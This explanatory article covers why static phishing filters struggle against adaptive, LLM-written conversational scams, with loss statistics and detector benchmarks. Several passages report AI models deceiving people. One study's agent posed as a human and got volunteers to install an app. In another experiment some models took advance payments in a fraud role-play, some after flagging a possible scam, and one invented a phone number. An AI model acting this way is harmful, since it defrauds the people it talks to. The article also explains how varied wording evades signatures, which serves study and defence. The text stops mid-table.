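# Why static phishing detection struggles against adaptive conversational scams, and what defences have been proposed

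## What is a conversational scam, and how do phishing filters work?

A conversational scam is a fraud carried out through an exchange of messages or speech, in which the harmful request may come late. Phishing, the older and better-known term, means deceiving someone by message or call into giving up information, access or money. Both are forms of social engineering, in which an attacker exploits a person's trust, fear or habits instead of breaking into a machine. Email providers, phone companies and security firms have filtered phishing for more than twenty years, and most of their filters judge one message at a time by its sender, links and wording.

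An invented case shows the difficulty. Joan, a retired surveyor, gets a text from an unknown number: "Hi Daniel, is tennis still on for Saturday?" She replies that it is the wrong number. The sender apologises, introduces himself as Mark and asks whether she plays. They chat for some days about knees and the weather, then move to an encrypted messaging app because Mark says his work phone keeps dropping texts. In the third week he mentions an uncle who trades gold. In the fifth he sends a link to a trading app, where Joan puts in £200, sees it grow to £260 and withdraws it. In the sixth he tells her the offer closes tonight and she should transfer £15,000.

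A conventional filter checking the first text would find no complaints against the sender, no link, and no wording shared with known frauds. The link in week five is the first thing a blocklist could contain, and by then the conversation has moved to an app whose encryption prevents its operator from reading the messages. The request for £15,000 is the incriminating message, but honest business partners might exchange the same words.

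Such frauds use every common channel. The costliest kind conducted by email is business email compromise, in which a fraudster takes over or imitates a business contact's account and talks an employee into an unauthorised transfer. Scammers often use text messages only to make first contact, as with Joan, and continue the relationship on chat apps. On the phone, the caller may pose as a bank's security team. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted in its figures on impostor scams that some of its costliest cases start with a fake security alert, after which the victim moves money to "protect" it. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) describes a call in which someone using a grandchild's cloned voice tells of a car accident, asks for money urgently and pleads for secrecy.

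A scam can also move from one channel to another. The FTC (2025) describes a case from October 2024 in which an older person received a forged email about a security software subscription, with a phone number to call with any concerns. The person called, and the people who answered took over the account and started a $50,000 wire transfer, which the FBI froze. An email filter could have examined only the initial email.

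### The layers of a conventional filter

Phishing filters first authenticate the sender. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), the owner of a domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. When a server connects to deliver a message, the receiving server checks that list. In an example from NYU ITP's *Email Authentication Protocols*, mail from a company is valid if it arrives from the listed address 1.2.3.4 and invalid if it arrives from 5.6.7.8. This check can run before any of the message text arrives. One weakness is that SPF tests the return address on the delivery envelope, which readers rarely see.

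DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a cryptographic signature to an email. The sending server uses a private key to compute the signature from the body and selected headers, and the receiving server checks it with a public key from the domain's DNS records. The check fails if the signed text changed in transit.

The third scheme, Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC), passes a message only if the domain in the visible "From" line matches a domain that has passed SPF or DKIM. Under the current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, a domain's owner can also ask receivers to take no action on mail that fails, quarantine it or reject it, and can request reports on the use of the domain's name. The IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, published this version on 20 May 2026. According to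 *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), one addition lets owners set a policy for subdomains that do not exist, which a forger can otherwise make up.

These three checks establish which domain sent a message, but not whether the domain's owner is honest. A fraudster who registers a new domain and configures it properly passes all three, and so does one who opens an account with a free mail provider. Filters therefore also keep a running reputation score for each server and domain, based on its age, sending volume and past complaints. A week-old domain that suddenly sends fifty thousand messages scores badly, but one that sends twelve leaves hardly any record to score. The three checks don't cover ordinary text messages or chat apps, where the filter has to rely on the phone number or account.

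Filters also use blocklists, which are shared lists of web addresses, domains and phone numbers reported by earlier victims or investigators. A mail filter looks up each link when the message arrives. Browsers often check again when the user clicks, which catches sites added to the list since then. Phone companies and call-screening apps run similar checks on incoming calls and texts. A blocklist can only catch links and numbers that someone has already reported.

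Filters use hashes to recognise the text of known scam messages, much as they use blocklists to recognise known malicious links. A hash function turns text of any length into a short string, which the filter compares with stored strings from known scams. With an exact hash, identical messages produce the same string, but changing a single comma produces an unrelated one.

Fuzzy hashing tolerates small edits. In one common design, the program slides a short window along the text and makes a cut wherever the characters inside the window meet a fixed arithmetic condition. It reduces each piece between cuts to one character and joins these characters into a signature. Because the cuts depend only on nearby text, swapping a name or an amount changes only one or two characters of the signature. The filter counts the edits needed to turn the message's signature into that of a known phishing message,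 converts the count into a similarity score, and flags the message if the score is high enough. The method works well on long messages sent in bulk with minor variations, but poorly on one-line texts, which yield too few pieces to compare, and on messages written from scratch.

Hand-written rules look for features of a message instead of matching it to copies of known ones. Apache SpamAssassin, a free filter dating from 2001, runs many tests on each message. Each test has a score, positive for suspicious features and negative for reassuring ones, and the filter marks the message as spam when the total reaches a threshold, 5 points by default. Suppose, with invented scores, that a link whose visible text names a different site adds 1.5 points, a phrase about a suspended account adds 2.0 and a poor sender reputation adds 1.8, while a valid DKIM signature subtracts 0.5. The total is 4.8, so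 the message gets through, but one more minor oddity would stop it. SpamAssassin can also combine layers of filtering by adding the results of authentication, blocklists, shared hashes and a text classifier to the same total.

To train a text classifier, developers collect messages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, and a training program uses them to set weights for how strongly each feature indicates either label. In the simplest kind, naive Bayes, each word multiplies the odds that a message is phishing. If "verify" occurs in 5% of phishing messages and 0.5% of legitimate ones, its presence multiplies the odds by ten. If "tennis" occurs in 0.1% of phishing messages and 0.4% of legitimate ones, its presence divides the odds by four. Newer classifiers use neural networks, which also take account of word order and context. Both kinds classify a message after receiving its full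 text, usually before delivery, and their weights stay fixed until someone retrains them.

### How to measure a detector

Any detector makes two kinds of mistake, and a single figure can hide either. Imagine 10,000 conversations, 100 of them scams, with these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | 80 | 20 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 |

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 conversations, 100 of which are scams, and flags 80 of the scams and 198 of the harmless conversations. Its recall, the share of scams it catches, is 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless conversations it flags, is 2% (198 of 9,900). Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are scams, is about 29% (80 of 278). About seven in ten alarms are false despite the low false-positive rate, because harmless conversations are so much more common than scams.

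Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is of little use here. This detector scores 97.8%, and a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%. Researchers who want one number often use the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which draws on all four cells. With TP for scams caught, FN for scams missed, FP for false alarms and TN for harmless conversations left alone:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

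It runs from −1 (every verdict wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every verdict right). For the table above, it is 0.47.

Precision and MCC both depend on how common scams are in the test. If half of the 10,000 conversations were scams, the detector would have a precision of 98% and an MCC of 0.79 with the same recall and false-positive rate. Unlike real inboxes, many test collections are about that evenly balanced.

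### The three stages of romance-baiting

Joan's case follows the pattern of romance-baiting, in which the scammer builds a romantic or friendly bond before steering the victim into a fake investment. "Pig butchering" is the more common name, but many researchers avoid it because it degrades the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) gives the most detailed account of how it works, based on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims between 2022 and 2025. Most of the insiders were low-level scammers from compounds in Southeast Asia, mostly trafficking survivors whom the researchers reached through charities, survivor networks and field contacts. Their testimony therefore covers daily work in those compounds in more depth than groups that operate elsewhere.

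Gressel and colleagues name the stages Hook, Line and Sinker. In the Hook stage, operators make contact by sending large numbers of "wrong number" texts and messages from dating or social media profiles. Within the first few conversations, they have to find out the target's name, age, job, city, family situation, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then decides whether to pursue the person. Operators encourage promising targets to move to an encrypted app, supposedly for privacy. The move takes the conversation out of reach of the first platform's safeguards and begins to isolate the target.

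The Line, or trust-building stage, lasts weeks or months. The operator writes often, mirrors the target's interests and keeps up a consistent persona, typically attractive, wealthy and self-made. One survivor had played a woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade chosen because most men would not ask about it in detail. The operator gradually brings up money, in the form of friendly mentoring.

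In the Sinker, or extraction stage, senior staff take over. They bring the victim onto a fraudulent trading platform, show early gains and often allow a real withdrawal, then press for larger and more urgent deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw those deposits, the staff invent fees, freeze the account or claim "system errors". In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the Hook and Line, and the other 13% handled the Sinker along with management, laundering and technical work. So most of the labour goes into ordinary-looking chat, the part that software might take over.

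Some conversational scams are shorter. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony for the US Government Accountability Office, describes scams in general as involving contact, engagement with a scheme and a request for payment on a false pretext. A fake bank official can complete all three steps in one phone call.

### How much money people lose

No agency sorts its figures by whether a fraud involved a conversation, so the amounts here come from related categories. The clearest contrast is in data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which received 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). The averages below are losses divided by complaints, including complaints that reported no loss.

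| Crime type, US, 2025 | Complaints | Reported loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing/spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 |

Phishing is the most frequent complaint but accounts for about 1% of the money lost. Part of that gap comes from how the FBI classifies complaints. It defines phishing narrowly, as unsolicited messages or calls that claim to come from a legitimate company and request personal details, financial details or passwords, and it gives each complaint only one crime type. It may therefore count a phishing email that led to a diverted company payment as business email compromise. Even so, the large losses are in categories where the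 scammer usually has to keep talking to the victim. The closest official proxy for Joan's kind of scam is cryptocurrency investment fraud, at $7.2 billion, about a third of all losses. The FBI says these scammers typically make contact by text, social media, advertisement or dating app and then quickly move to a messaging platform.

The FTC records how scammers first reached their victims. In its 2025 data, scams that began on social media account for $2.1 billion in losses, more than any other form of contact. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Consumers Lost $2.1 Billion in Social Media Scams in 2025* (2026) lists $1.1 billion each for phone calls and for websites or apps, $639 million for texts and $569 million for email. Email, which has the most developed filters, had the smallest losses of the five. But according to the FTC's analysis, more than 40% of the people who lost money to social media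 scams had ordered something from an advertisement, often without any conversation. Investment scams ($1.1 billion) and romance scams ($298 million) are closer to conversational scams, though some of the investment scams also started with an advertisement.

More recent British figures cover authorised push payment fraud, in which the criminal persuades the victim to make the bank transfer. Losses reached £316 million in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier, while losses to payments the account holder never authorised fell by 2%, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Investment fraud accounted for £126.3 million of the £316 million. Purchase scams made up 69% of cases but only £66 million of the losses. For the whole of 2025, the banking trade body UK Finance (2026) traced 66% of cases and 32% of losses to online platforms, 17% of cases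 and 28% of losses to phone networks, and 1% of cases and 7% of losses to email. Another 24% of losses had an unknown origin.

Scam losses in Singapore fell to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, from over S$500 million a year before, though eight in ten victims had handed over the money themselves, as Chua reported in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* (2026).

All these totals leave out people who never reported a loss. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026) gives $15.9 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, which already includes FBI data, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice. It also cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Adjusting for underreporting, the FTC estimates that fraud may have cost US consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024,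 when reported losses were about $12.8 billion. The estimates are imprecise because nobody knows how underreporting varies with the size of the loss. For people aged 60 and over, the FTC estimated a 2024 cost of between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion.

The role of AI is even harder to determine from complaints. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. This count can miss cases where AI wrote the messages, because a victim who thought they came from a person would have had no reason to mention AI.

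## How well can software now carry on a scam conversation?

Experiments and interviews with scam workers partly show how much of the conversation software handles, which complaint figures can't show. The software is usually a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can write and converse. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. News coverage often merges three claims about LLMs and fraud: that LLMs write fluently, that their writing persuades people, and that criminals use them at scale. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model can write flawless messages that persuade nobody, and a scam ring can use AI every day only for translation.

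### Passing for a person

The closest published test to a real romance-baiting scam is a seven-day trial that Gressel and colleagues ran over WhatsApp. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and that each of them would chat with two partners. One partner was a trained person, and the other, unknown to the volunteers, was an LLM agent, a model inside a program that gives it a memory and a schedule. Both partners followed a week-long plan that the researchers had drawn from scammers' playbooks and victims' chats, but they kept the conversation platonic. Thirty-two people enrolled and 22 finished.

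The agent ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. People can recognise an ordinary chatbot because it replies instantly in long, tidy paragraphs and never writes first, so the researchers added software that shortened and delayed the replies, kept daily summaries of the chat and restarted the conversation after long silences. The agent still made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself twice, but it explained these away by claiming to be forgetful.

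Some participants became suspicious, usually because their partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of those who did decided that the partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mostly to hindsight. The participants also had a much easier task than a scam victim does, since they knew that one of only two partners was an AI.

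The evidence on speech is more limited. *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (Fang, Bowman and Kang, 2024) reports an early experiment in which voice agents attempted several common phone scams. The agents completed 36% of attempts overall, and 20% to 60% depending on the scam. These figures measure whether an agent could complete every step, which for a bank transfer meant 26 actions, not whether it could persuade a doubtful person. For many of the scams, most failures came from speech transcription errors.

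Listeners in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) could not reliably tell AI-generated scam calls from recordings of people. They took breathing and hesitation as signs of a human, but some AI clips were designed to include them. They also labelled some monotonous human recordings as AI. Neither this experiment nor the earlier one measured whether a person answering an unexpected call would hand over money.

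### Persuading people

On the last day of the WhatsApp trial, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app, which stood in for a real scam's fake trading platform. The AI partner got 46% of participants (about ten in a group of 22) to install its app, and the human partner got 18% (about four).

Participants also gave the AI partner higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007; chance alone would produce so large a difference in about 7 of 1,000 such trials). The differences were clearest in emotional trust and in how connected participants felt. The AI partner also scored higher for reliability, but that difference could more easily be due to chance. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI partner, and one called its company "almost addictive".

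The trial may well overstate the AI's advantage over a professional scammer. The human partners came from the first author's university, had six hours of training and chatted as part of their jobs. They lacked a scam worker's months of practice and the fear of punishment that drives forced labour. The human partners also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool under a different pretext, so the choice of app may explain part of the gap.

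There are other reasons not to treat 46% as a forecast of how many people would pay. Most participants came from a university and its networks. The researchers asked them to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas many targets of a real scam never answer the second text. Installing a free app is also much less risky than sending savings to a stranger. Other limits could make the figure too low. The participants were probably more used to technology than typical victims, and AI companies have since released much stronger models.

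Far more evidence concerns politics and charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with either an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for them.

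In the last experiment, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a real £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage might not fully carry over to a scam, because it came at least partly from writing more and replying faster. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A chatbot posing as a person has to keep to much the same limits, and the agent in the WhatsApp trial sent messages of 10 to 30 words. Such a chatbot would lose its lead over the coached debaters, but they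 shifted opinions by 9.7 points, about twice the 4.7 points achieved by ordinary members of the public.

Two other results are relevant to fraud. Whether people felt that their partner had lied to them had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were false. The AI's effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That would matter much less to a scammer than to a political campaign, because a scammer can collect the money the same evening or write again every morning.

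Conversation does not always increase sales, either. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose from a set of products, one in five of which was sponsored. Replacing the search page with a chat agent that merely listed sponsored items first did not significantly change how often people picked them. The experimenters had also predicted that the conversational versions would raise sales, but sales rates ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across the versions, with no significant difference between them.

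Field experiments on phishing mostly test single emails. The most useful comparison is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues at TU Berlin and partner institutions. They sent test phishing emails to 7,741 staff at TU Braunschweig, another German university, as part of its security training. For the AI-personalised emails, a program searched the web for each person's address, summarised what it found and wrote a message based on the summary.

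| Type of email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic emails together had a click rate of 3.9%, and using AI to write a mass email made no real difference. The AI-personalised emails cost about $0.03 each and had a click rate of 10.0%, more than two and a half times as high. That figure is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. As a share of those delivered, which is how the other rates are calculated, it would be 10.4%. The emails written by a senior phishing researcher had a higher click rate, 24.2%, but each took him or her seven minutes. Only 99 of these were delivered, so the rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17% to 34%.

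Personalisation probably raised click rates by less than the comparison of 10.0% with 3.9% suggests. The personalised emails went only to staff with some information about them online, and most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to some of the staff with an online presence, and between 3.3% and 7.6% of them clicked, depending on the subgroup. Other features of the experiment could have raised or lowered the rates. The university had told everyone that a phishing exercise was coming, the researchers used fairly small models that could run on their own hardware, and the spam filter was set to let the emails through.

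Above all, the experiment did not test dialogue. Recipients either clicked on a link or didn't, and the software never had to respond to their doubts. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), in which 12 of 108 older people fell for at least one AI-written email, did not test dialogue either.

Security companies publish click rates for AI-written phishing, but some don't publish how they ran the test. Those figures are close to useless, because click rates depend heavily on the test's design. Czybik and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment with 112 participants in which as many as 44% clicked on emails written by GPT-4, and as many as 79% on emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. Their own generic emails got about 4%. Unless a vendor discloses who received the emails, what they contained and what they were compared with, readers can't tell whether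 a claim that "half of employees clicked" reflects the use of AI or some other feature of the test.

### What scammers use AI for

The best account of criminal use comes from the insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed. Thirty of them held more senior posts, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. From late 2024, the researchers also asked 34 people about AI.

All 34 workers reported using ChatGPT in their daily work, mostly by copying and pasting. They used it to rewrite rough drafts in a certain style (such as "upper-class professional"), translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and suggest replies to victims. Thirty mentioned instructions to connect through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. Managers also told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Face-swapping software was also common for brief "verification"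 video calls.

In all these uses a person still runs the conversation. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described anything closer to automation, such as generating many variants of the "wrong number" text or letting one worker handle several AI-drafted chats at once. The researchers received no reports of software running the whole trust-building stage, let alone an entire scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying AI companies for each message. They also considered the extraction stage too critical to leave to software, because a mistake could waste weeks of work.

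The finding that 87% of staff in one Myanmar division worked on contact and trust-building therefore doesn't show how much has been automated so far. The researchers reconstructed that division's structure from insiders' accounts, floor plans sketched by trafficking victims, and staffing data confirmed by personnel managers. Other compounds may divide the work differently. The 34 people are also not a random sample of the industry, though their unanimity makes it unlikely that AI was rare in the places they knew.

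Journalists have since documented tools made for this work. AP's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026) draws on tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers. One of the scammers, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, was a trafficking victim who had to pose as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, and records he smuggled out show about 50,000 targets in a single month.

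C4ADS (2026), a security non-profit that worked with AP, examined two sets of software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One translates between more than 100 languages and includes a role-playing chatbot powered by GPT-4, which a worker can load with knowledge of a trade. The other manages conversations on 15 platforms, generates automated replies and helps workers pass victims to one another. Both were on sale, and their buyers took in tens of millions of dollars, according to an analysis of cryptocurrency payments by the firm TRM Labs. Serious criminals therefore bought the tools, but the total doesn't establish how much of the money they would have made without them. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared its findings.

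More automated operations may already exist. Anthropic found over 4,700 AI personas that had interacted with 25,000 people in dating scams, according to KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*. Criminal use of AI at scale is thus well documented, at least as an aid to human scammers, but nobody has measured how much of the conversation the software writes or how many more victims pay because of it.

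### Cost and refusals

The cost of running a model, or the model's refusal to take part, could keep scammers from automating the whole conversation. That cost is falling quickly. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimated the cost of a romance scam by having AI agents run one in a simulated online environment. Very small models couldn't run the scam on their own, and the leading commercial models' safeguards prevented their use. But mid-sized open models, which anyone can download and run, could do the work for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour.

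If that holds outside the simulation, the insiders no longer have their reason for preferring trafficked workers. AI companies could also do less about the problem, because a developer cannot suspend the account of someone running a downloaded copy of its model.

Another experiment gives less reason to trust the commercial safeguards. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten current models play a seller who offers free garden furniture online and wants a $70 delivery fee in advance. The instructions described the task plainly and never used the word "scam". In each conversation, the same model also played the buyer, in one of four versions from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), at a computing cost of about 2.5 cents per payment.

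The models behaved very differently. Grok 4.7 refused every time. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but agreed to take payment on delivery, which removes the fraud. GPT-6.1 Sol Pro took an advance payment in 90 of its 120 conversations. In 133 of the paid conversations, the seller went ahead even after flagging a possible scam in its reasoning or messages. *Cheap Date?* and Squire's experiment used different frauds and different instructions, so their results don't strictly conflict. Safeguards may work better when a task looks suspicious, and asking for a delivery fee looks ordinary.

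The 61% does not measure how often people would pay, because the buyers were models instructed to want the furniture, and the simulation was not hidden from them. The differences between the buyers are more informative. Three of the four versions paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. One of these three was cautious and objected to paying in advance, but usually accepted an offer to pay half now and half on delivery. The guarded buyer, which looked for evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person, paid in only 21%.

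Even that defence failed against sellers that made up an identity. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. The simulation allowed no calls, so the buyer could not check the number before paying, as a person could have.

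## Why do fixed signatures fail when every message is newly written?

A signature is a stored pattern from a known bad message, such as a hash, phrase, link or rule, that a filter checks new messages against. A filter can store the pattern only after someone has received and reported the message, so a signature protects only people who are sent the same thing later. In the Braunschweig phishing exercise, a language model wrote a separate email for each person at about three cents apiece, so a scammer has little reason to send the same text twice.

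Suppose a scammer sends 100,000 identical texts one after another, one recipient in a hundred reports the text immediately, and the phone company creates a signature after ten reports. The tenth report comes after about 1,000 texts, and the filter blocks the remaining 99,000 or so. If the scammer words every text differently, no text gets more than one report, the company never creates a signature, and all 100,000 texts arrive. Creating a signature after a single report wouldn't help, because the scammer never sends that text again.

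The scammer needs far fewer than 100,000 versions. If a signature takes k reports and a share r of recipients report the message, about k/r copies of each version get through, which here is 10/0.01 = 1,000. Ten versions would let 10,000 messages through. With 100 versions, each sent 1,000 times, the filter would block almost nothing, because the scammer would finish with each version just as its signature became ready.

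Real conditions are usually worse for the filter. If only one recipient in a thousand reported the text, 10,000 identical copies would get through. An opening like the one Joan received, "is tennis still on for Saturday?", gives people little to report, and victims of romance-baiting may not recognise the fraud until their savings are gone. A signature for such an ordinary sentence would also block genuine messages from people arranging a game.

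### Small edits and full rewrites

Fuzzy hashes tolerate small edits, but not full rewrites. Suppose a hashing program cuts a long email into 40 pieces and turns each piece into one of 64 possible characters, producing a 40-character signature. Changing a name and an amount alters about two of those characters. If a language model rewrites every sentence, the program cuts the text in different places and each piece produces an unrelated character. The old and new 40-character signatures would then match in fewer than one position on average, by chance.

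A similarity hash measures shared runs of characters, not meaning, so it doesn't match a rewritten scam email to the original even if both make the same request and name the same bank. Lowering the similarity threshold doesn't help, because the hash of the rewritten scam is no closer to the original's than a harmless email's is.

Hand-written rules tolerate somewhat more variation. A rule that adds points for "account" near "suspended" will match any email containing that pair, whatever the rest says, but a writer can choose other words. *Next-Generation Phishing* (Afane, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared old phishing emails with versions rewritten by a language model. The old emails relied on words such as "urgent" and "large payment", while the rewritten ones used "membership", "confirmation" and "account update". A rule that matched the new words would also catch a lot of ordinary business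 mail.

### Why old training data goes stale

A trained classifier doesn't need an exact match, so it should handle new wording better. It can still fail when the mail it classifies differs from the mail it was trained on, a problem called data shift.

A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the odds that an email is phishing by a factor for each word. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 20. The word "verify" multiplies them by 10 and "urgent" by 8, which gives 80 to 20, a probability of 80%. In a rewritten version, "update" multiplies the odds by 1.5 and "membership" by 0.8. Because the classifier's weights suit the old wording, the new email gets odds of only 1.2 to 20, or about 6%, even though both emails are attempts to steal the same password.

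Phishing also changes without AI. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained several classifiers on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested them on phishing from 2015 to 2024. The best model's F1, a score that is high only when both precision and recall are high, fell from 99.5% on mail from the same period as its training data to 84.4% on the later mail. Some of the later phishing came from a second collection, so the drop reflects a change of source as well as the passage of time.

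Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of LLM-written mail more directly in *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*. They trained seven neural classifiers, including one of their own design, on human-written mail and tested each on human-written and LLM-written collections. ModernBERT, a language model adapted for classification, classified 99.2% of the human-written test emails correctly, but 87.3% of the LLM-written ones. The other classifiers' accuracy fell by between 6 and 10 percentage points.

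For the classifier that the researchers designed themselves, those losses were mostly false alarms rather than missed phishing. Its recall on the LLM-written collection was 98%, but its precision was only 82%. An unfamiliar writing style can cause either kind of error. The problem also occurs in reverse. After training only on LLM-written mail, the simplest network the team tried classified just 72% of the human-written mail correctly.

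### Early tests of commercial filters

The best-known figures on commercial filters are from 2024 and are now outdated, because both the filters and the models have changed since. Afane and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite 600 phishing emails from a public collection, then ran the originals and the rewrites through three filters along with 600 harmless emails. When GPT-4o was given a few examples to guide its rewriting, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 88.0% for Gmail, from 96.2% to 88.6% for Proofpoint (a commercial filter for businesses), and from 95.8% to 86.5% for SpamAssassin.

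The researchers rewrote only the phishing emails, so the extra errors should all be missed phishing. For Gmail, that means about 106 more misses, or more than one in six of the phishing emails. On a second collection of longer advance-fee frauds, Gmail lost only 6 points and Proofpoint 3. So in 2024 the filters still caught most of the rewritten mail, and the loss depended heavily on the kind of fraud.

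Gmail did much worse in a smaller test using the same generation of models. In Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails*, Gmail let through 86% of 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4, and Outlook let through 96%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also marked 58% to 66% of legitimate AI-written emails as spam. Its filter may have been reacting to something both sets had in common, such as the sending account, rather than to the fraud. The two tests used different emails and sending arrangements, so their figures for Gmail don't contradict each other, but the gap between them shows that a single block rate is weak evidence of how well a filter works.

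### Ten detectors on LLM-written phishing

In a later and broader benchmark, researchers tested ten detectors on public collections of human-written and LLM-written messages. Five came from academic research, and the other five, including SpamAssassin, are openly available tools. The researchers used each detector as released, without retraining, and compared them by MCC, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

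Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on the LLM-written messages. SecureNet, an academic model that did best on human-written phishing, fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The exception was Phishing Email Agent, which rose from 0.22 to only 0.27.

The researchers warn that the overall gap can't isolate the effect of LLM authorship, because the human-written and LLM-written messages came from different collections. Those collections may also differ in age, topic, length and the kind of harmless mail included. The test also leaves out much of the information available to a working mail service, such as how a sender has behaved over the past month.

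Two of their comparisons avoid the dataset problem. In the first, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in three ways: by replacing words with synonyms, by following a fixed set of rewriting rules, and by letting a language model reword the text fairly freely while keeping the names and other details consistent. The underlying frauds were identical, so any difference in detection must come from the rewriting.

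The paraphrasing method clearly affected the scores, but not in the same direction for every detector. SecureNet scored 0.74 on the synonym versions and 0.46 on the free rewrites. ScamLLM, another academic detector, fell from 0.57 to 0.01, which is about the same as random guessing. SpamAssassin rose from 0.23 to 0.42. A vendor could therefore test a filter against one kind of paraphrase and report good results without learning much about how it handles other kinds.

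The freely rewritten messages that got past the best detectors had the same fraudulent aim as those that were caught, but contained fewer blunt demands. Mentions of a login or account were 36 to 38 percentage points less common, requests to submit information were 32 to 39 points less common, and urgent wording was about 15 points less common. In another part of the benchmark, a chatty style alone did not significantly affect whether the best openly available tool missed a message that SecureNet had caught.

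Scoring the persuasion in a message doesn't solve the classifiers' problem. The benchmark team used software to rate how strongly each message combined techniques such as authority, scarcity and liking. In human-written mail, every combination they reported was stronger in phishing than in harmless messages. In LLM-written mail, only two combinations were still stronger in phishing, while twelve were slightly stronger in harmless messages and seven showed no significant difference. Language models made the phishing more persuasive, but for most combinations they raised the scores of harmless mail even more. As more people use models to polish their ordinary emails, a warm and persuasive tone becomes weaker evidence of fraud.

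The second controlled comparison kept the prompts and the workflow the same and changed only the model that wrote the phishing. These are the MCC scores of six of the detectors:

| Detector | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4 | Gemini | Claude | Llama | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| ScamLLM | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| PhishingV3 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
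| SpamAssassin | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| T5-Phishing | −0.09 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
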